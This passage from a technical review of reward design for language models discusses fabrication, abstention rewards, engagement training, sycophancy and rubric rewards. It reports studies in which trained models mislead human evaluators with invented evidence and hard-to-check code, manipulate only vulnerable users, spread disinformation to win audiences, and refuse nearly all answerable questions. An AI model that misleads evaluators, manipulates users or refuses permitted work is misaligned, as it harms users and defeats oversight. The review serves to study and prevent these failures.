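The rates for trained policies are averages of three runs. The last two columns apply the penalties for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 to the answers to real questions.

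Neither reward model could check facts, so each rewarded answers that looked good. The Qwen reward model favoured confident specifics. On the two starting policies' answers, it scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below it. The starting policies already fabricated most of the time, so training against this reward model reinforced that tendency.

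The Llama reward model gave high scores to answers that looked diligent. Policies trained against it typically responded to a factual question by explaining how to look up the answer. Testing the reward model on the starting policies' answers would not have predicted this. It scored invented answers and honest uncertainty equally for the Qwen policy, and scored invented answers 0.56 standard deviations higher for the Llama policy. It scored the Qwen policy's invented answers lower than honest uncertainty only after that policy was trained, by 0.47 to 0.59 standard deviations. Perhaps the starting policies rarely deflected questions in the style that this reward model scored highly.

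A model can learn to deflect questions without becoming more honest about uncertainty. The Llama policy trained on the Llama reward model refused nearly every real question, although it had answered 35% correctly before training, and it still invented details in 30% of the probes. The Qwen policy became more selective. It was right on about 64% of the real questions it answered, compared with 46% before training, but it gave only about half as many correct answers in total.

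With a penalty of 3, the policy that answers almost nothing ranks first, because these small policies were wrong so often that abstaining scored better than answering. A policy that answered only the 35% of questions the starting Llama policy got right would score 0.35. Evaluators should therefore report the share of questions answered next to any penalised score.

Accuracy and the capture index barely distinguished the two reward models, so the usual checks on a reward model would not have revealed either failure. Larger policies may behave differently.

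### When training makes wrong answers harder to catch

Human evaluators can reject a fabrication if they notice it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to notice. They used two tasks:

- **Questions about stories.** The policy, built on Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators through a freelancing site, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
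- **Programming.** A 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote Python programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

For the stories, the researchers trained one policy against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the trained or untrained policy had written them.

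| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the policies hardly became more accurate. The last row covers only questions that both the trained and untrained policies got wrong, so it compares how convincing their wrong answers were. The evaluators were still careful. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the untrained one's.

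Both story policies invented evidence, but the untrained one's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained one produced plausible quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's program.

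Later work casts doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that during training the policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of each story, which was too little to determine the answer in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models saw none of the story, so they could not recognise a right answer. Training could therefore reward only how convincing the argument sounded, and the policy could not learn to be right.

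Chandna and colleagues repeated the training against the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they again left out parts of the story but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Part of the original result may therefore depend on the older model or other details of the set-up.

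Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique published on LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They argue that truncation is common in training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulates people who lack time to check a long source. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, but their own evaluators could at least see the passage.

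The critics repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, truncation affected about a third of prompts, and the critics expect it to explain less of the result there. The original study is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn to persuade when its reward is computed without the information needed to check the facts, which is consistent with Wang, Du and colleagues' probe. It is weak evidence about training in which the policy and the reward model both have the information they need.

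### Rewards that give credit for abstaining

A developer can build the penalty for wrong answers into the training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a fabricated one. These scores set the threshold for answering at 0.5, so a model earns more on average by answering than by abstaining only when its answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

The third value matters in GRPO because the method compares the answers in a group with each other. Suppose one answer in a group of two abstains and the other fabricates. If everything except a correct answer earns −1, both get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the difference. With three values, the abstention earns 0 and the fabrication earns −1, so their advantages are +1 and −1, and training favours abstaining. If the group instead contains an abstention and a correct answer, their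 advantages are −1 and +1, and training favours answering. In *TruthRL*'s experiments, abstention rose over training in the first kind of group and fell in the second.

*TIAR* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, reports that three-valued rewards reduced hallucination by 19.1%. That figure alone does not show whether the policy abstained only when it would have been wrong.

*TIAR* also describes a method by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which the user sets the threshold t. Abstaining earns 2t − 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, an answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, which is higher than the reward for abstaining only when p exceeds t. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule on a different scale, since multiplying their scores by 2(1 − t) and adding 2t − 1 gives these rewards. The new scale helps in training because rewards stay between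 −1 and 1. At t = 0.9, the original rule would subtract 9 points for a wrong answer, and a few such answers could dominate an update.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, adjusts the credit for each question:

reward for abstaining = (1 − p*) − correction

Here p* is the estimated chance that the policy can answer the question, and answering earns p* on average. Before the correction, abstaining earns 0.7 if p* is 0.3, but only 0.2 if p* is 0.8. The correction changes during training, pushing the reward for abstaining towards −1 when the policy refuses too often and towards 1 when it refuses too rarely.

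### Whether penalties make models evasive

Under a scoring rule that penalises mistakes, the best policy is still to answer whenever the model is confident enough. With a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 90% sure scores 0.6 points more on average by answering than by abstaining. But training may never find that policy, so the common objection that a penalised model will stop answering could still hold in practice.

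*KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer led to excessive abstention early in training, from which the policy did not recover. Suppose a policy initially gets 20% of questions right. Answering earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while abstaining earns 0. If the policy cannot yet tell which questions it can answer, training will raise the probability of abstaining on all of them. In *KARL*'s experiments, most of the groups of responses that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so the policy was trained on few examples in which answering was the better choice.

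Once the policy nearly always abstains, it gets little further training signal, because a group of eight abstentions has identical rewards and therefore zero advantages. If the policy abstains with probability 0.9, 43% of groups will contain only abstentions, and at 0.99 this rises to 92%.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the KL penalty can stop working at the same time, so it may not pull the policy back either. A simplified policy illustrates this. Suppose that one parameter θ sets the probability of abstaining, a = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and that the reference policy abstains with probability a₀. A small increase in θ then changes the average reward and the KL divergence at these rates:

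reward: a(1 − a) · (reward for abstaining − average reward for answering)

KL: a(1 − a) · log[a(1 − a₀) / (a₀(1 − a))]

Both shrink towards zero as a approaches 1. If a₀ is 0.1, the pull from the KL penalty is about 60 times weaker at a = 0.999 than at a = 0.5.

Removing the credit for abstaining encourages guessing again. In *KARL*'s comparison, a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy, including on tasks outside the training data, but eliminated abstention and left hallucination rates high. A safer approach is to start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as accuracy improves, so that abstaining doesn't score better than answering on almost every question early in training.

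There is also some evidence that a moderate reward for abstaining can work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward across several models and datasets. Moderate values significantly reduced wrong answers without severe losses in performance, particularly in larger models. Models can also become evasive without a penalty for mistakes. Wang, Du and colleagues' Llama reward model had no explicit rule about mistakes, yet one policy trained with it left 98% of ordinary questions unanswered.

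Developers can detect evasiveness by checking whether a policy refuses questions that its starting version reliably answered, and fabrication by checking whether it gives specific answers to questions that have no answer. Developers should run these checks early and often, since a policy that has stopped answering may not recover.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can answer and state how likely it is to be right, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. The user can then decide whether that likelihood is high enough. But training can distort stated confidence. For example, Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate. Training therefore needs a separate reward for stating confidence accurately.

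A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score, a common choice, is the squared difference between the confidence q and the outcome c, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Abstention as an Action* names a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues, which combines correctness with a Brier score, as the closest to its own repair. With equal weights, such a reward is

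reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer is correct with probability p and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest at q = p. A model with a 30% chance of being correct averages 0.09 if it states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%.

The Brier score alone would be easy to exploit. A policy could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. The reward for correctness prevents this only if it has enough weight. Let A be the weight on correctness and B the weight on the Brier score. With honest confidence, the average reward is

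A·p − B·p(1 − p) = (A − B)·p + B·p²

If correctness has a weight of 1 and the Brier score a weight of 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer scores 0. Equal weights remove this incentive to answer wrongly, but an answer with a 10% chance of being right then scores only 0.01 more than one with no chance, so training does little to push the model towards better answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* therefore requires the weight on correctness to exceed the weight on the Brier score.

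Answers trained with this reward can still sound misleading. Kalai and colleagues note that stating confidence as a number produces unnatural sentences, such as one giving a date of birth with a confidence of 1/365. In such cases a hedge, a less specific answer or a question to the user may be more helpful. The method also needs a reliable way to mark an answer correct, and a long answer may contain dozens of claims with different chances of being true.

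### Rewards for long factual answers

For long answers, a developer can have a judge model split the text into separate claims and check each one against a source. The simplest reward is the share of claims that the source supports, but a policy can maximise this by making one safe claim. The reward therefore also has to count detail and relevance, for example:

reward = S/N + c · log(1 + S) + 0.5 · relevance

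N is the number of claims, S is the number of those claims that the source supports, c is the weight on detail, and relevance is 1 if the answer addresses the question and 0 otherwise. A hypothetical comparison with c = 0.1 shows what each part does.

| Answer | Supported claims | Share supported | With detail | With detail and relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
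| Full answer with two errors | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.69 |
| True facts on another subject | 30 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

A score based only on the share of supported claims ranks the full answer last. If the score also rewards detail, the full answer ranks above the single sentence but below the long list of irrelevant facts. If it rewards relevance as well, the full answer ranks first.

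The weight on detail also sets a confidence threshold for each claim. With c = 0.1, adding one more claim to the full answer raises the average reward only if the claim's chance of being supported is above about 81%. With c = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 58%, so too large a reward for detail again encourages guessing. Rubrics that give points for each topic covered can create the same pressure, and false claims can increase during rubric training.

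A developer can choose c by deciding how confident the policy should be before it adds a claim. That threshold changes with the number of claims already in the answer, so it is worth calculating for both short and long answers. The judge also has to check claims against a source it can read. Otherwise the policy can earn the reward for detail by inventing convincing claims, as it did with the Qwen reward model.

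## User ratings and engagement as training signals

Users often cannot tell whether an answer is right, yet their reactions are among the cheapest training data a developer can collect. Paying annotators to compare tens of thousands of answers is slow and expensive, whereas a popular chatbot collects ratings, replies and return visits every day at almost no cost. Developers can use these signals as training rewards and to decide which version of a model to release, so a flaw in the signals can distort both the training and the choice of version.

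### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A reaction to one reply, from users who choose to react | Everyone who doesn't react, and problems that appear later |
| Pairwise vote | Which of two replies a person prefers | Errors the person can't detect, and whether either reply is good |
| Conversation length | How many messages the user sends | Whether the user went on out of interest, confusion or habit |
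| Time spent | Minutes in the app | Whether the user got anything from them |
| Return visits | Whether the user comes back days or weeks later | Whether the visits do the user any good |

Conversation length is especially hard to interpret. A reply that solves the user's problem may end the conversation, while one that misunderstands the question may lead the user to send more messages correcting it. Time spent has the same problem, and it also goes up when answers take longer to read, so it can reward padding. Return visits are closer to a considered judgement because the user has had time to notice mistakes. But measuring whether users return within 30 days means waiting that long for the data and keeping each user on the same model throughout.

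Video recommendation shows why switching from one behavioural measure to another may not be enough. People click on a video before they have seen it, so ranking by clicks rewards misleading titles. Ranking by watch time removes that reward because it counts what happens after the click, but it favours long videos and videos that people find hard to stop watching, whether or not they are later glad they watched. A chatbot trained on such a measure has more ways to raise it than a recommender does, because it writes new text for each person instead of choosing among existing videos.

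### Chai Research's retention experiment

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to make these characters more engaging. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

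"Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users" trained separate reward models on labels from the records of Chai, a chatbot app, which contained 50 million partial conversations. One label marked a reply as good if the user went on to send a set number of further messages. Another marked it as good unless the user pressed the button to regenerate it. A third used star ratings, which Chai requests for 5% of replies. Each time the user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 4, which leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged.

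Chai tested the reward models by randomly assigning live users to either the plain chatbot or the chatbot with a reward model, and usually compared conversation lengths over twelve hours. In a longer test, it followed new users for 30 days with three reward models that differed only in their training labels. The table gives the changes relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
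|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 with the plain chatbot, a 30.3% gain raises that to about 13%. The margins of error on these gains are about 4.5 percentage points, so the combined label's lead over retries alone could be chance.

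Two measures of engagement can favour different models. In Chai's tests, the reward model that lengthened conversations most retained the fewest extra users. Chai normally ran a 30-day test on a reward model only if it had beaten the previous best on conversation length, so its usual procedure could have rejected the retry label before measuring user retention.

The star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars in 84% of ratings, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Models that predicted ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by about 9% and 10%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies mattered more than seeking top ratings.

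The gains had not levelled off. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and choosing among 16 drafts instead of 4 lengthened conversations by another 14%. Engagement also depends on more than the text, since a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3% and a two-second delay by 6%.

The researchers assumed that people talk longer and come back more often when they find a chatbot captivating. They did not measure whether users were less lonely, slept worse, saw less of their friends or later wished they had spent the time differently. The paper is a company's account of its own product, and some of its numbers are still placeholders. The abstract gives the increase in conversation length as up to 70%, but the largest gain in the tables is 51%.

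### Training a chatbot to make people laugh

Chai's researchers described best-of-n as a first step towards training the chatbot itself. Jaques, Shen and colleagues had already tried that with much smaller models in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020). They put more than 40 chatbots online, collected about 45,000 exchanges with users, and computed 30 possible rewards from the text. They then checked which rewards were higher for upvoted replies.

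Upvoted replies were not associated with longer conversations, so the researchers left conversation length out of their main reward. That reward combined eight measures, including positive sentiment in the user's next message and laughter, counted from strings such as "ha" and "lol". They trained the policy only on stored conversations, so no one responded to its replies during training. A KL penalty kept it close to the original chatbot. Without the penalty, a policy rewarded for asking questions produced only questions, and every reply ran to the maximum length.

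Eighty crowd workers then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The last column combines users' laughter and positive sentiment, in standard deviations.

| Chatbot | Total rating (out of 35) | Laughter and positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | −0.04 |
| No KL penalty | 8.7 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, first version | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, second version | 11.3 | 0.25 |

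The chatbot that drew the most laughter and positive sentiment was rated almost five points lower than the untrained one. Jaques and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to repetition, which probably arose because the small dataset had led the policies to a narrow range of high-reward conversations.

In an appendix, the researchers trained another version of the chatbot on one reward at a time. Its total rating fell from 18.6 to 13.6 when they rewarded only conversation length, and to 13.0 when they rewarded only laughter. Every other single reward also lowered the rating, so this is weak evidence against length or laughter in particular.

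The two teams also assigned credit for conversation length differently. Chai's continuation label treated a reply as a failure if the user left soon after it. Jaques and colleagues gave reply n in a conversation of N turns

reward = γ^(N − n) · N

with γ = 0.5, so later replies earned more than earlier ones. Near the end of a long conversation, the same reply could count as a failure under Chai's label and earn the highest reward under this formula. Raw behaviour doesn't determine which reply deserves the credit, and developers have to make that choice themselves.

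### The GPT-4o update

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as well as flattering users.

That was the second of OpenAI's two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents the behaviour as a side effect of trying to make the model useful and supportive. A 2025 forum post with the same title quotes that account's explanation that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

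The second account is more specific about the training. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI's primary reward had previously kept sycophancy under control, but the update's changes, including the new reward from users' ratings, left it with less influence. A simplified example shows how this can happen without any change to the primary reward. Suppose that the total reward is

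(1 − w) · primary reward + w · rating reward

and that an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward but 3 points lower on the rating reward. Its overall lead is 1 − 4w, so the honest reply wins only while ratings make up less than a quarter of the total.

OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the sycophancy, and the testers who felt that something was off had not been explicitly told to look for it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the incident, the company had told the testers to focus on tone and style, and it released the update anyway because the A/B tests were favourable.

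The A/B tests were a poor check on this reward because the tests and the reward both relied on users' immediate reactions. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in such a test whether or not its advice has improved. The testers' doubts were more independent evidence, though nobody had quantified them.

In its first account, OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to add more guardrails for honesty. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes another lesson OpenAI drew, that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". OpenAI said this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

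Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data in training risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI considers this kind of feedback often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something did go wrong. Chai's star ratings give this view some support, because low ratings were more informative than top ones. However, users can also give a thumbs-down to an honest reply they did not want to hear, so a developer would still have to check what, if anything, the low-rated replies got wrong.

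### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training on user ratings can produce behaviour that most users never see, unlike GPT-4o's flattery, which was easy to notice because so many people saw it. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings based on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

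A hypothetical example shows why this can increase user approval. Suppose honest replies earn approval from 60% of users, while manipulative ones earn it from 90% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the rest.

| Strategy | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Manipulate everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
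| Manipulate only vulnerable users | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

Targeted manipulation raises average approval by 0.6 percentage points, which many A/B tests would be too small to detect. But the exact solution of the training objective optimises the distribution of replies for each prompt separately. Provided that vulnerable users can be identified from what they write, a lead of 0.3 in approval with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the manipulative reply by exp(3), or about 20, whether these users make up 2% of the population or half of it. A rare group provides fewer training examples, which should slow the learning but doesn't change the optimum.

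Checking a random sample of conversations gives little protection. A sample of 100 contains only two vulnerable users on average, and 13% of such samples contain none. Evaluators therefore need test users with particular vulnerabilities. Williams and Carroll are also cautious about continued safety training and about using judge models to filter out problematic outputs, saying only that these remedies "may seem promising". The model is still rewarded for any manipulation the filter misses.

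The experiment depends on how the simulated users give approval. It shows that training can produce a manipulative strategy when users reward it, but not how often real users would do so.

Deployed models can adapt to the person asking without training on that person's feedback. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on claims by invented users. They measured the rate of inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that called for correction. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised this rate by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect.

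### Competing for customers, voters and attention

A policy can also learn to deceive when it competes for a whole audience. El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) optimised language models to win over audiences in simulated markets, elections and social media, then measured other changes in the models' behaviour.

| Setting | Gain | Accompanying changes |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
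| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Deception and disinformation increased even when the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. A developer therefore can't assume that an honesty instruction in the prompt will keep a model honest once training rewards dishonesty.

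The percentages are relative increases, which alone don't show how common each behaviour was. An increase of 188.6% could mean a rise from 1% of posts to 2.9%, or from 20% to 58%. Populist rhetoric is also not deceptive in itself. The results depend on how the simulated audiences respond to being misled. Real customers can return a product and warn others, so deception may be less profitable over a longer period than in a single sale. The study still shows that modest gains in the measured objective can come with much larger increases in harmful behaviour that nobody rewarded directly.

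### When engagement is evidence of value

One reasonable argument for training on engagement is that people who dislike a chatbot can leave, and someone who comes back a month later has had time to reconsider. If the purpose is entertainment, as it is at Chai, the user's enjoyment is a large part of the value. Irvine and colleagues also point out that annotators have trouble judging how engaging a reply is, whereas users' behaviour shows it.

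Some people want affirmation for good reasons. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies as emotional support, but others worried that these groups were the most likely to become dependent on such replies. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, but that figure was estimated from keywords on one forum and doesn't show how common dependence is.

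Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when people ask for help with their lives, neither their approval nor their continued use reliably shows that they benefit. A person can enjoy smoking, keep buying cigarettes and still wish they didn't smoke. Similarly, a worried user may keep returning to a chatbot that relieves the worry for an hour without helping to resolve it. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve. They also cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that sycophantic models made people more dependent and less inclined to act in others' interests.

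The two positions mostly concern different uses. Retention is fairly good evidence that a storytelling app entertains people. It is much weaker evidence of an adviser's quality, because the best advice may leave the user with no need to return.

### Whether people really vote for flattery

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them, and that reward models learn this preference from their votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether people have this preference, using pairwise judgements from Chatbot Arena users, crowd workers (HH-RLHF) and annotators in five countries (Community Alignment). A judge model scored how strongly each reply agreed with the user.

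| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak, and part of it comes from cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena voters also favoured agreement, by 23 percentage points, on moral and interpersonal questions where the user's claim was invalid. Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable reply in such cases.

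A weak preference can still matter in training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, which is close to the 57% of Chatbot Arena votes that matched a simple preference for longer answers. In training, that small bias towards length has led to large changes in policies. A bias towards agreement could have a similar effect, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these votes, so their study doesn't show whether it does.

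Some sycophancy may come from training models to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the replies in 1,617 conversations in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on them. Warmth training raised error rates on factual and medical questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and 11 points when they stated a false belief. Two of the models were also trained in the same way on cold replies and performed about as well as before or better, so the added errors seem to come from warmth rather than from further training. The study did not involve user ratings, but rewarding a model for high ratings could have a similar effect if users rate warm replies highly.

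Tests for sycophancy can also penalise tact. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) examines four common measures of "social" sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings and using indirect language. Psychologists associate much the same features with receptiveness, which means showing that one has considered another person's view while being willing to disagree.

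The researchers took Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them to sound more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy. Training a model to lower those scores could therefore make it blunter without making its judgement more independent.

In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared original and receptive versions of the same advice. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the gain was slightly larger among people who agreed that the person asking was in the wrong. For language models' replies, which were already more receptive, the gain was only 0.13 points. Participants thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the receptive version, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone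 followed the advice.

Isley and colleagues measured deference separately from tone by comparing a model's verdict on a conflict told in the user's own voice with its verdict on the same conflict told in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the user's perspective made no difference on average, and higher scores mean the model sided with the user.

| Model | No change | Told to be more receptive | Judged first, then revised the wording |
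|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Simply asking both models to be receptive made them more deferential. When they reached a verdict first and then revised only the wording, they became much more receptive with almost no change in deference. At least in moral advice, a model can therefore be warmer without becoming less independent, but developers have to check the verdict and the tone separately.

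### Stated aims and independent evidence

Companies describe their aims differently. Chai openly treats retention as its main target. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o incident that ChatGPT should "help users explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". Ibrahim and colleagues cite company documents in which OpenAI aims for models that are "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic for a "warm relationship" with users. Readers cannot tell from such statements which signals enter the reward or how heavily each is weighted.

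Outsiders can test how a model behaves, but this gives only indirect evidence about the reward it was trained on. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without any user profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so developers clearly differ in how well they control it. Some users in Noshin and colleagues' study thought ChatGPT's habit of ending with another offer of help was meant to keep them talking. They may be right, but the habit could also have come from annotators who found such offers helpful.

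Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose whether they optimise each mode of a chatbot for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Auditors could then check the model's behaviour against that disclosure. The researchers also want providers to rerun the same tests after each major update, which would show whether a new version had become more affirming.

### Signals that may track benefit better

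**Delayed ratings** are users' assessments of a conversation days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot about a romantic partner's ambiguous behaviour. The user may rate every reassuring reply highly, although weeks of reassurance delay an honest look at the relationship. Asking later about regret could reveal that harm. They propose that developers first use voluntary follow-ups for evaluation, and train on them only after validating them. The proposal is an argument, not a trial result. They acknowledge that responses may be few and biased, and that follow-ups raise privacy concerns.

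Sparse feedback is a serious obstacle in training. Jaques and colleagues found that users voted too rarely for votes to be a good training signal, even when asked to use the buttons, and fewer still are likely to answer a survey weeks later. A predictor of the eventual outcome could spread this late feedback over a conversation. If Φ is the predicted outcome, then

credit for a reply = Φ after the reply − Φ before the reply

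Suppose the predicted chance that the user will be glad of the advice rises from 50% to 65% after a clarifying question, then falls to 40% after a flattering reply. The question gets a credit of +0.15 and the flattering reply gets −0.25. If the developer adds these credits to the real outcome and sets the prediction to zero at the end of the conversation, the credits always sum to the negative of the starting prediction, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. But if the developer trains on the predictions alone, the predictor becomes another reward model that the policy can exploit.

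Task outcomes, such as whether a program passes a thorough set of tests or a support request stays resolved, avoid some of the weaknesses of opinion. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, evaluators approved many more programs after the model was trained, although the programs had hardly become more correct. Personal advice rarely has a comparable test. Whether users followed the advice is a poor substitute, since people in Luettgau and colleagues' study followed it without becoming better off.

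**Reflective judgements** record what people endorse after some thought, which may differ from what pleases them at once. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, showed almost no preference for agreement, which suggests that how developers collect judgements can matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these annotators may have paid more attention to values than Chatbot Arena's voters did. But the two datasets also contain different people and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reflection. Isley and colleagues' participants considered both how good the advice was and whether someone would listen to it, and they still preferred tactful disagreement to blunt disagreement.

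These slower signals may be more useful for choosing between models than for training them. Suppose 70% of users of the current model say a month later that its advice helped, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 75%. By a standard calculation, the developer needs about 1,250 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If one user in ten responds, the developer has to invite about 12,500 users per version. The developer of a widely used chatbot could do that before each major release, but would also have to check whether the people who answer differ from those who don't.

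## Rewards from rubrics, model judges and automatic tests

Requests for medical advice or an explanation of a research field have no single right answer to check against, and user ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. Developers therefore increasingly use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A judge model reads the policy's answer and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Unlike a single overall score, these marks show which criteria earned the policy its reward. But the judge can mark criteria wrongly, and the rubric can omit something important.

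### How a rubric becomes a number

A criterion with a positive weight describes something the answer should do, and one with a negative weight describes something it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

reward = (positive weights met + negative weights avoided) / (sum of all weights)

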